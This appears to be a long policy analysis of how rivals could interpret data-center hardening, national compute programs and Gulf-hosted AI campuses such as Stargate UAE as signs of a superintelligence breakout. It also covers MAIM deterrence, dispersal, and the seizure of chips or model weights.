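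A buried site would also remain partly exposed. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be buried easily. A gigawatt of buried chips produces a gigawatt of heat, and removing it takes cooling equipment at the surface. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), notes that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. The buried chips would survive, however, and the owner could restart them after replacing the damaged chillers.

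### The missile-defense comparison

Hendrycks and colleagues compare restraint in fortifying data centers to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile-defense sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Each country relied on its ability to retaliate. If one had built a good enough shield, it could have hoped to strike first and survive the response, and the other would have had to build more missiles or consider striking early. Under MAIM, a fortified data center is a similar shield because it protects a bid for superintelligence from the sabotage meant to deter it.

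Both superpowers housed their missiles in silos of thick concrete and steel. Many strategists considered this stabilizing, since there is little point in attacking missiles that will survive. Under MAIM, datacenters would be located like silos but not hardened, because a superintelligence project that survived an attack could end the nuclear standoff that surviving missiles preserve.

A thick roof is also harder to interpret than a missile-defense site, which had one obvious purpose. The treaty allowed anti-aircraft missiles, which posed a similar problem because some might have been able to intercept warheads. It therefore forbade upgrading or testing them for that purpose. An equivalent rule for AI might allow protection against drones but forbid sites deep enough to survive heavy bombs.

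### Why companies build in remote places

A remote location is very weak evidence of intent, because a planner who wanted to spare cities from an attack might pick the same places as a developer looking for cheap energy. Developers plan to put 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. A proposed campus in rural Utah would cover forty thousand acres and have its own gas pipeline. Abilene's developers wanted West Texas wind power, and Google is building in Norway, which has abundant hydropower. China's government promotes Inner Mongolia, where Huawei built its Horinger site, for its cool climate and cheap renewable energy.

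By contrast, the builders of Colossus used an empty appliance factory in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people, because a new building would have taken too long. A suspicious rival might still conclude that they were using civilians as a shield.

A Chinese analyst would learn more from who could rent a data center's machines than from the history of its site, even when that history makes the location look alarming. In 2025 the U.S. Energy Department selected four of its own sites for private AI data centers, including Oak Ridge and Savannah River, which had both produced material for nuclear weapons. It cited the sites' existing power infrastructure and the prospect of faster permits.

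### Data centers underground and under guard

The largest AI data centers now operating are all above ground. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) describes the bunker business as an expensive niche that developed to protect computers from natural disasters or even nuclear strikes. In 2018, Tencent opened a data center in tunnels in the hills of Guizhou, China, with plans for about 300,000 servers, but it built the site for cloud services and storage before the current AI boom. *Data Centre in a Mine Located in The Alps* (Madgula, 2025) describes Intacture, a civilian data center in the Italian Alps that is being built in a working mine where cheese, wine and apples are also stored.

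*Renaissance unveils subterranean data centre design* (Salivio, 2026) describes a commercial design for a much larger site, which could hold up to 1,000 megawatts of computing equipment within 30 acres. The design's promoters emphasize easier permits, less noise and protection from severe weather, and hope to sign their first deals in Virginia in 2027.

The United Arab Emirates may be the first country to bury part of a very large AI project. It planned a single 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but will now probably spread most of it across several sites, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering building some facilities underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming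 and probably blast-resistant concrete. The account relies on anonymous sources, who did not say how close the plan was to final. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

Fear of ordinary war is a much stronger explanation for these changes, although a country preparing to protect a breakout might make all of them too. The review began soon after Iran started firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbors. Iranian strikes in March damaged Amazon data centers in the Emirates and Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map purporting to show the location of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is near an air base that hosts American troops. The choice of what to put inside the mountains also fits a fear of ordinary war, whereas moving the biggest AI cluster there first would have been harder to explain that way.

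Other countries now have similar reasons to protect their data centers. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by Yandex, disrupting email, payments and navigation across Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Ukraine was not trying to stop a superintelligence, since Russia is years behind in AI.

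These attacks make hardening less informative. Suppose, for illustration, that a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a country is preparing a breakout, and that a country preparing one would fortify its sites 60 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of countries not preparing one would have fortified their sites before 2026, seeing fortification would have raised the rival's estimate to 57 percent. If 40 percent of them would do so now, it raises the estimate only to 14 percent. The advice on hardening in *Superintelligence Strategy* suited the time when it appeared, a year before the attacks on Amazon, when few owners had an ordinary reason to fear missiles.

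### What would separate the readings

The table sets out both readings of each choice and a further fact that would help to tell them apart.

| Choice | Innocent reading | Alarming reading | Fact that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote site | Cheap land, power and cooling | The owner expects an attack or wants privacy | Whether power there is actually cheap, and whether ordinary customers use the site |
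| Blast walls, backup power | Storms, terrorists, insurers' demands | Preparation to survive sabotage | Whether the owner protects its other data centers equally well |
| Air defenses | A nearby war | Cover for a breakout | Whether refineries and power plants nearby have them too |
| Burial | Free cooling, permits, disasters | Preparation to survive bombing | Whether the stated purpose explains the depth and the choice of chips |
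| Many sites | Service close to customers, scarce power | No single strike can stop the project | Whether each site can carry on the research alone |

Modest protection has the most innocent explanations. Jones reports that operators have long installed blast-proof windows and vehicle barriers against car bombs. In The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, a security vendor estimates that walls and server protection might add 5 to 7 percent to a site's cost. For the $30 billion first phase in Abu Dhabi, that would be about $2 billion. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends a common security standard, partly so that companies can prove to investors, insurers and customers that their sites are safe.

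Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows how a mismatch between a site and its stated purpose can help observers interpret hardening. Iran said it built the plant inside a mountain to protect it from attack, which was believable. But the plant had room for only about 3,000 centrifuges. At 1 SWU a year each, they would have taken more than thirty years to enrich a year's fuel for one large power reactor, but starting from low-enriched uranium, they could have made enough material for a bomb in about seven months. Western governments cited the plant's size when they accused Iran of hiding a weapons program.

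A data center's size does not reveal its purpose. The closest thing to a telltale sign would be a buried site full of the newest AI chips, with its own power supply and no customers.

### Dispersal for customers and for survival

Cloud companies already divide their services among several sites so a fire or power cut at one does not stop the rest. flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones* explains that this design relies on sites failing independently. If each of three sites had a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day, independent of the others, two or more would fail together on about one day in 3,400. Iran's drones disabled two of Amazon's three groups of data centers in the Emirates at once, and the usual backups failed. Most customers recovered by moving to other regions, but Amazon could not restore data that existed only at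 two of the damaged facilities.

Dispersal for survival needs sites that are farther apart, with separate power and complete copies of whatever the owner wants to keep. For a superintelligence project, that means the models, the research code and the staff's tools. Spare chips would be another sign of planning for survival, since a commercial operator loses money on idle machines.

Dispersal weakens MAIM even if nobody intends it to. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that attacks on scattered hardware run by different organizations would probably only slow a project. He notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack destroyed 11 percent of a project's chips, research would slow by only 6 percent under the square-root rule.

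### Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards

Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS), a 2025 proposal, recommends the protection that MAIM discourages. Countries would harden their data centers and spread important infrastructure widely, eventually beyond Earth. The proposal addresses a concern similar to MAIM's, that a country convinced it can never catch up has a reason to strike first. Its approach comes from computer security, where defenders assume that any system can be broken and try to make attacks require too many resources.

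MARS also assumes that bombing a data center would achieve little once a superintelligence existed, because the model might fit into a few terabytes and its owner could keep copies elsewhere. Those copies would preserve the model but wouldn't replace the chips that run it, about ten million in the earlier conversion example. Destroying most of those chips would still greatly reduce the work the model could do.

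If both countries followed MARS, neither could gain much from a surprise attack. But they also couldn't stop each other's intelligence recursion, so a country that was falling behind might attack before its rival's protection was complete. According to the proposal itself, MARS could increase the risk of losing control of a superintelligence, and better monitoring is needed.

Two RAND proposals use resilience differently. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* suggests mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race. Unlike MARS, the rideout strategy addresses the fear of a rival's new AI. A country confident that it could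 withstand that AI has less reason to bomb the data center producing it.

### Whether protection calms or alarms

Protecting a computing site can remove the owner's pressure to finish a project before someone destroys it. It also reduces a rival's warning margin, because the project takes longer to disable. Suppose a breakout takes six months, detection takes two and disabling the project takes one, which leaves a margin of three months. If burying the site raises the time needed to disable the project to three months, the margin falls to one month. With a four-month breakout, the margin would fall from one month to minus one, and the rival would have to act before it was sure a breakout was under way.

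Hendrycks and Khoja would treat hardening in defiance of warnings and demands for transparency as "ample confirmation" of belligerent intentions. That inference is too strong for a country that other enemies are already bombing. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe a possible American strategy of hardening, secrecy and a promise of massive retaliation. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. An unsigned reply published with their article suggests threatening an underground data center while it is still under construction. The attacker would have years to act, but would be attacking an unfinished site that might never hold a dangerous project.

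Israel faced a similar choice over Fordow, Iran's buried enrichment plant. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity", in which Israeli bombs could no longer stop its nuclear program. Burying the plant gave Israel a reason to attack early, but Israel didn't attack the program until 2025, and American bombers then hit Fordow with much heavier bombs than Israel had. Rivals can evidently resist the pressure to attack early for years, though Israel also had an ally that could still reach the plant.

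The balance also depends on which attacks the protection stops. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missile threats alone and be dangerously unstable. If the owner had also hidden its work, a rival might fire at the wrong data center. Good computer security could therefore be more destabilizing than physical hardening, although countries also need that security to keep terrorists from stealing their models.

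Protection against drones, storms and car bombs probably reduces tension overall, since it defeats weak attackers but would barely delay a superpower. Burying a leading lab's main cluster deep underground probably increases tension, because it would greatly worry a superpower and still leave the owner's cooling equipment exposed. An owner with innocent reasons for going that deep could let inspectors count the chips as they enter the site.

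## National compute programs: industrial policy or hedging

Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a government supports AI compute partly to keep open the option of a breakout. But a government that wanted that option would probably do some things that one interested only in economic growth would not.

### Five tests for a deliberate hedge

A government that is hedging might have officials who say they want the option, as some Japanese politicians have said about nuclear weapons. It might hold compute in reserve, get legal authority to take over private data centers, or write plans that specify what would trigger a takeover. It might also spend more on compute than commercial returns could explain.

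A plan with a trigger is strong evidence of hedging, although the trigger may have nothing to do with superintelligence. Emergency legal powers over compute are weak evidence, because most governments wrote them for wars and disasters. Idle chips are also weak evidence, and a sensible hedger would have few of them. If national compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a fixed reserve that starts at 10 percent of the total falls to 4 percent after one year and 1.6 percent after two. The government would do better to let companies use the chips and keep a legal claim on them.

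A program that shows none of these signs is probably *commercial growth*. A program is *insurance* if it mainly protects the country against losing foreign suppliers, and a *deliberate hedge* if the government wants to be able to attempt superintelligence later. It is *open pursuit* if the government has already decided to try and admits it.

### The proposal for an American Manhattan Project

A 2024 proposal by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would have had the United States openly pursue AGI. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* quotes the commission's recommendation that Congress fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as AI that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning. According to MeriTalk, the proposal was the top recommendation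 of 32.

The commission wanted the executive branch to be able to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give the project's supplies a "DX rating", the higher of two priority levels under the Defense Production Act. Suppliers have to fill DX orders before ordinary defense orders and commercial orders, so the project would have had priority over most weapons programs for chips.

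Congress has not created the program. The commission's main request in 2025 was for a quantum technology initiative, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025). A rival could fairly cite the 2024 proposal as evidence that some influential Americans want a breakout, but it is poor evidence of government policy because the commission only gives advice.

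### Stargate, the Genesis Mission and the White House accord

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but private companies own and finance it. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Emirati investment firm MGX said they intended to spend $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, about a fifth of what the biggest American technology companies were expected to spend on compute clusters in 2026. Commercial competition can explain a project of that size, and the government has no known claim on the machines beyond its general emergency powers.

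The Genesis Mission is a better candidate for a hedge because the Energy Department runs it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a platform that will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can help run experiments and learn from them. Some of these laboratories design nuclear weapons. They already have the guarded sites and security-cleared staff that a breakout would need, but few of the chips. Solstice, a machine announced in 2025 for Argonne National Laboratory, was to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That is about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.5 percent of the ten million in the earlier conversion example. Scientific research is enough to justify a program this small, though its managers could be useful to a national project.

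The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is even weaker evidence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a voluntary one-page pact between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for the companies to accept four layers of checks, such as outside reviews and independent board-level oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws. Basu reports nothing in it that would give the government a claim on anyone's compute. A plan to take over data centers would have needed Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the American capacity, but they did not sign.

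### American preparations that resemble a hedge

The best evidence of American hedging is in less prominent documents. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, recommends that the Pentagon make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to their computing resources in a national emergency. This is close to a contingency plan. The recommendation's stated purpose is to prepare for a major conflict, but the same agreements would work for a breakout, since the president can declare the emergency. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan and describes many kinds of agency action on them, so a cautious rival would assume that the Pentagon has at least worked on this one.

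The government is also gaining more access to the models. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). In June, according to Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), Trump signed an order asking some developers to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. By September the government had not published the framework for these reviews. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gave the government "priority access". Cybersecurity and ordinary military use explain these arrangements well enough, but the arrangements would still save time in a conversion because the government would already have working contracts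 and an early look at each model.

Other facts are hard to reconcile with a deliberate hedge. Congress let the president's Defense Production Act powers lapse in 2025, although keeping them in force would be the cheapest part of any hedge. Ferguson puts the budget of the federal center that evaluates frontier models at $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top lab can earn. In 2025, *America's Superintelligence Project* quoted a former lab researcher who said the government "doesn't really know what's going on in the labs". The American programs therefore look mostly like support for commercial growth, along with war planning that a later president could use for a breakout.

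### How a rival would read "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the new term covers whatever the existing legal definition of AI covers. That definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so the new term also applies to spam filters. The president's science adviser had to propose a new legal definition by November 28, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026).

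A rival who read the order literally could see a government-wide commitment to build superintelligence, and the surrounding statements would not reassure them. CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026) reports that Trump had announced the new name at the United Nations while calling international control of AI a "globalist scheme". The AI Action Plan's first sentence describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

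Chinese reactions were nevertheless calm. China's Foreign Ministry said it "respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports the scholar Jiang Yuhao's complaint that a new name would not fix AI's failure to raise productivity outside the technology sector.

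The Chinese analyst Mei Yang (2026), in *From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence"*, took the order more seriously, though not literally. Mei noted that superintelligence does not exist yet and that the legal definition had not changed. He thought the name was partly meant to keep fears about future systems from slowing today's industry. But he also read it as a sign that Washington was turning AI from a commercial field into a national strategic project. His evidence included the Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October that reports directly to the president. The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members come from agencies including those for trade and defense research. Mei compared it to the cross-agency groups that China's leaders set up for their own priorities.

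The task force is a more informative sign than the new name, because a body like that could plan a conversion, while renaming AI takes little effort and adds no capacity. But the new name does make budget requests less useful as a warning. A federal budget request for "superintelligence" would once have alarmed any foreign analyst who found it. Now the request might be for a children's competition, one of the White House initiatives mentioned in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026), so a real superintelligence program could use an accurate title and attract little attention.

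### China's adoption plans and computing network

China's published plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy. The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, covers industry, science, consumption, public services and government. It sets targets for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. China can meet these targets without superintelligence by using many cheap, adequate models.

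This strategy also reduces China's need for the best chips. *Two Loops* (2026), published by USCC, the same commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, argues that China's factories generate valuable data as they adopt AI, and that open models reduce the compute they need to adopt it. China could therefore gain industrial advantages even if foreign controls kept it from training the largest models. A government that expects these gains has less economic reason to gamble on a crash project, although it might still fear someone else's project.

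China's national computing network looks more like a hedge. Since 2022, under its "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, Beijing has directed new data centers toward eight regional hubs, many of them in areas with cheap power. It has also been working on standards and platforms for sending jobs to whichever site has room. Such a system would make it easier for a government to see what its data centers were doing and to put them to work on one project. The slow links between hubs would matter little for research agents.

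China's idle data center capacity was mostly the result of bad planning, though a test based on unused capacity would misclassify it as hedging. In July 2025 Reuters reported that many data centers were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity and that officials were considering a national network to sell the rest. Local governments and companies had overbuilt during a boom, often without enough customers or the right chips. Officials who wanted a secret reserve would have had little reason to look for buyers.

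State support for domestic chips is the clearest case of spending that commercial motives do not explain. In 2024, the third phase of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47.5 billion. Authorities have also pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic AI chips that do less computing per watt than Nvidia's. Many of these companies would choose Nvidia on price and performance alone. The spending makes sense as insurance, because China could lose access to foreign chips at any time. It also builds latent capacity, and Beijing would not have to choose between insurance and a breakout until it wanted to attempt a breakout.

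### Evidence that Beijing wants superintelligence

In April 2023, the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's second-highest decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which would include an ordinary chatbot. The state also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose researchers do aim at human-level AI. The most explicit statement came from a company, Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, in September 2025 described AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the eventual goal.

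*America's Superintelligence Project* suggests that Chinese infrastructure investments of about $250 billion, adjusted for local prices, could be "a first decisive move" toward a coordinated superintelligence strategy. Spread over five years, that would be $50 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the biggest American companies were expected to spend in 2026. The price adjustment also makes the investment look larger than it is, because cheap Chinese construction does not make imported chips cheaper. By the same reasoning, a Chinese analyst could read Stargate, announced by the president and twice the size, as a decisive first move by the United States.

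The public evidence fits adoption and insurance much better than a national bid for superintelligence, though it does not rule out a secret program. China has the legal powers to convert its data centers quickly if its leaders change their minds, but those powers apply to every industry, so they are little evidence of its plans for AI.

### Europe, Britain and India

Middle powers have public compute programs too, with far fewer chips. In 2025 the European Union announced plans for up to five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips. If the chips were as fast as Nvidia's GB200, all five together would roughly match Colossus 2, a single American site. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 chips, each about as fast as an H100. The British government plans to expand its public AI compute twentyfold by 2030. India's government subsidizes access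 to more than 38,000 chips, most of them owned by private cloud companies.

The table compares these programs with the converted American stock. It generously assumes that all of each country's chips can work together, and it treats India's mixed chips as H100s. Research speed follows the square-root rule.

| Program | H100-equivalents | Time for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Research speed |
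|---|---|---|---|
| American stock after conversion | 10 million | 28 hours | 100% |
| EU, all five planned sites | 1.25 million | 9 days | 35% |
| India | 38,000 | 10 months | 6% |
| Britain, Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 6 years | 2% |

Neither Britain nor India could make a credible attempt at a superintelligence breakout with its public compute. Europe might be able to start one after its gigafactories open, but the American figure is from January 2026, and the American stock is still growing. If that stock grew 2.5-fold a year, converting it two years later would yield about 62 million H100-equivalents, and European research would go only 14 percent as fast as American research.

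The speeds in the table also assume equally good models and staff, which Europe does not have. Ferguson writes that Europe really has only one AI company, France's Mistral, whose best model was 114th on one ranking in mid-2026. Britain has more of the necessary people, but many of them work at Google DeepMind in London, which belongs to an American company whose main data centers are elsewhere. An effort by any of these countries would matter more if it continued while the United States and China paused.

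Europe's program is mostly insurance. The European Chips Act of 2023 lets the European Commission require certain subsidized chip factories to fill priority orders during a declared supply crisis. That declaration is an activation threshold, but the power applies to chip shortages, and these factories make hardly any AI processors. Ward-Jackson and McBride propose thresholds for activating Europe's "AI latency", and each member country would first need a strong national group, such as Mistral or an expanded version of Britain's AI Security Institute. No government has adopted their plan. The United States has offered allies "sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Hardware and models bought from American companies would offer little protection if the United States cut off access.

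### The tests side by side

| Test | United States | China | European Union | Britain and India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared option | Seeks "dominance" in AI | Ambiguous interest in AGI | No | No |
| Reserved or idle compute | No known reserve | Idle in 2025, mostly by accident | No known reserve | No known reserve |
| Authority to take over compute | Strong but temporary | Very strong | Weak | General emergency powers |
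| Plan with a threshold | Recommended for war | None public | Chip shortages only | None public |
| Spending beyond commerce | Mostly science and defense | Mostly domestic chips | Mostly independence from suppliers | Mostly research and access |
| Judgment | Commercial growth, with some elements of a hedge | Commercial growth and insurance | Insurance | Britain: insurance; India: growth |

The judgments for the United States and China are the least certain, because both have intelligence agencies and military budgets that could hide a conversion plan. Such a plan would cost very little, since it might require only lawyers, a few engineers and a list of sites.

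### When the companies are already in pursuit

The leading American companies are open about their interest in superintelligence. In January 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was turning its aim toward "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Later that year Meta set up a division called Superintelligence Labs. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. Giella reports that Wang recently warned against handing society over to AI and doubted that humanity could control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement".

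A government whose companies are openly pursuing superintelligence gains latent capacity without having to pay for it or leave any record of wanting it. This makes the spending test especially unreliable. The biggest American technology companies spend more on data centers than current demand explains, but investors' hopes for much better AI can explain the difference without any government plan.

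Inaction is just as ambiguous. Ferguson describes one race between companies and another between superpowers, and argues that Washington made a conscious decision not to regulate AI. In May, Trump postponed the order on reviewing new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A president would protect that lead whether the goal was to have the option of a breakout or only economic growth.

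Purchases that no company would make for itself are better evidence of whether a program is industrial policy or hedging. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that the United States may soon need to start building a fully secure, gigawatt-scale data center for a national project. The AI Action Plan calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies, but ordinary intelligence work would not need a gigawatt-scale site.

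Hedging also requires that the state can decide whether and when to use its option, but an American company could begin an intelligence recursion without the government's permission. To hold a real hedge, Washington would need the ability to stop its own companies, and so far it relies largely on their voluntary promises. Beijing has more control over its companies, so their restraint would be better evidence of its intentions than American companies' restraint would be of Washington's.

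## Compute built abroad, in the Gulf and in allied states

American AI companies are also building data centers abroad, where other governments control the land and electricity. A site in Abu Dhabi might combine an American company's chips, an Emirati utility's power and an OpenAI model. Which country's latent capacity the site adds to depends on who controls the land and power, who owns the chips, who runs the site day to day, who controls the model weights, and who can stop others from using the site.

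Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) examines which models and workloads the United States should allow in which countries, and on what terms. The risks it lists include theft, sabotage, the host's legal powers, dependence on the host and physical attack. It counts both training and inference for research as frontier development, which matters for a breakout that relies on research agents. The paper defines the problem but leaves estimating the likelihood of each risk to later work.

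### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a 1-gigawatt first phase, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The first phase is Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. In December 2026, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported that G42's data center company had finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them. The site therefore probably has little compute running yet. For comparison, the whole country had 476 megawatts of data center capacity in operation, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026).

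The table assumes 2 kilowatts per chip, as at OpenAI's Abilene site, and compares each stage with the ten million H100-equivalents in the earlier conversion example. Research speed again follows the square-root rule.

| Stage | H100-equivalents | Gain if added to the American stock | Speed if the host used it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 megawatts | 250,000 | 1% | 16% of American speed |
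| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | 1.25 million | 6% | 35% |
| Whole campus, 5 gigawatts | 6.25 million | 27% | 79% |

Extra chips help most where there are few, so the same site could matter far more to the host than to the United States. The last column assumes that the host's models and staff are as good as those in the United States, which is not true of the Emirates.

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, so there is little practical difference between the company and the state. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate the cluster. It is less clear who will own the chips, because the American export terms keep changing.

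In October 2025 Washington approved Nvidia exports to the Emirates only for American companies such as Oracle, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. In November the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. G42 had to run the chips under a set of controls it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which Fast Company Middle East has described. At 2 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use about a third of the first two buildings' power capacity.

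A rule that took effect on July 10, 2026, removed the license requirement for approved buyers. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) names Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, along with G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, among them OpenAI and Oracle. Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. To keep it, they must become American companies by then or apply again. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

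Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the rule dropped the security conditions on earlier shipments. It also ended limits on Chinese customers' remote access to Emirati data centers, because those limits were part of the licenses. The Emirates agreed in 2025 to cut its AI ties with China, but Leber and colleagues saw no new concession on China in return for the rule. General American bans on certain users and uses still apply.

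The next table gives rough judgments of who has each kind of control at Stargate UAE.

| Control | Who has it | What they could do, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati government and G42 | Cut the power in minutes, occupy the site in hours |
| Chip ownership | American companies, G42 or both | Sue, over months or years |
| Daily operation | OpenAI and Oracle | Switch the chips to other work in minutes |
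| Model weights | OpenAI | Delete them in minutes |
| Denial of use | The host through power, OpenAI through the weights, Washington through supplies | Minutes for the first two, months for the third |

In a crisis, legal ownership would probably matter least.

### If Washington wants the site for a breakout

The president has some power over OpenAI and Oracle because both are American, and the companies could cut off the site's customers within minutes. The Emirates would notice at once, because many of those customers would be Emirati. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the most advanced models. The Emirati government could accept the loss, demand something in return or shut off the site's electricity. It could also warn other countries, which would then detect the breakout sooner.

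All this would be a lot to give up for a 1 percent, or even 6 percent, gain in research speed. OpenAI would also have to send its best research model to a building that another government could enter.

Washington would do better to keep Stargate UAE serving customers, and to move more customers there, than to use it for research. Each workload moved would free chips in the United States for research. The host would have no obvious reason to object, the research model could stay in the United States, and fewer customers would lose service, so rivals would have less to notice. Stargate UAE can therefore add to American latent capacity without running research experiments. This works only while the site has spare capacity, and privacy laws would keep some customers' data from moving.

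### If the host withholds or seizes the compute

Withholding compute is quick and reversible, which makes it useful for bargaining. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy compare compute hosts to the oil exporters in OPEC, and think that a credible threat to take even a single-digit share of world supply offline could cause real harm. At 1 gigawatt, Stargate UAE would equal about 8 percent of the world's AI compute in January 2026. Its share will be smaller when it opens, because world compute is growing fast. The Emirates would also lose revenue by making the threat, and probably access to American models and chips.

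Seizure would give the Emirates the machines but not necessarily a frontier model. OpenAI could delete its weights if it had a few minutes' warning, and encryption might protect them if it had none. The Emirates could then load an open-weight model and probably have it running within weeks. Emirati institutes have also trained their own models, such as Falcon. With the first 200 megawatts, a training run as big as the largest of 2025 would take about 46 days. But Leber and colleagues note that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies. Seized chips would help the Emirates replace foreign AI services much more than overtake the companies that built those services.

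A lack of spare parts would reduce a host country's computing capacity slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty chips and chip memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days, or roughly nine faults a year for every hundred chips. At that rate, if every fault ruined a chip and the host could replace none of them, it would still have about 91 percent of its chips after a year. Failed cooling pumps or network switches could stop many chips at once, but engineers could strip some racks for parts to repair others.

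Falling behind would hurt the host more. If world compute grew 2.5-fold in that year, the surviving chips' share of it would fall to 36 percent of what it was at the seizure. Washington could therefore punish a seizure by stopping new deliveries, though this would take months to have much effect. It has no well-established way to switch off installed chips, and Nvidia said in 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch.

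Democracies also take control of foreign technology companies. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government issued an order that let it block decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker in the Netherlands. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which packaged most of the chips the company made in Europe. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The Emirates would have a similar problem with chips that depended on American software and parts, although a working data center would keep running longer after being cut off than a factory that lost its packaging plant.

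The worst outcome for the United States would be for the host country to seize the weights of a leading research model along with the chips. The host could copy the weights, keep using them after the chips wore out, or pass them to China. The companies can reduce this risk by keeping their best models in the United States, which is the sort of workload limit Brookings has in mind.

### If a rival attacks

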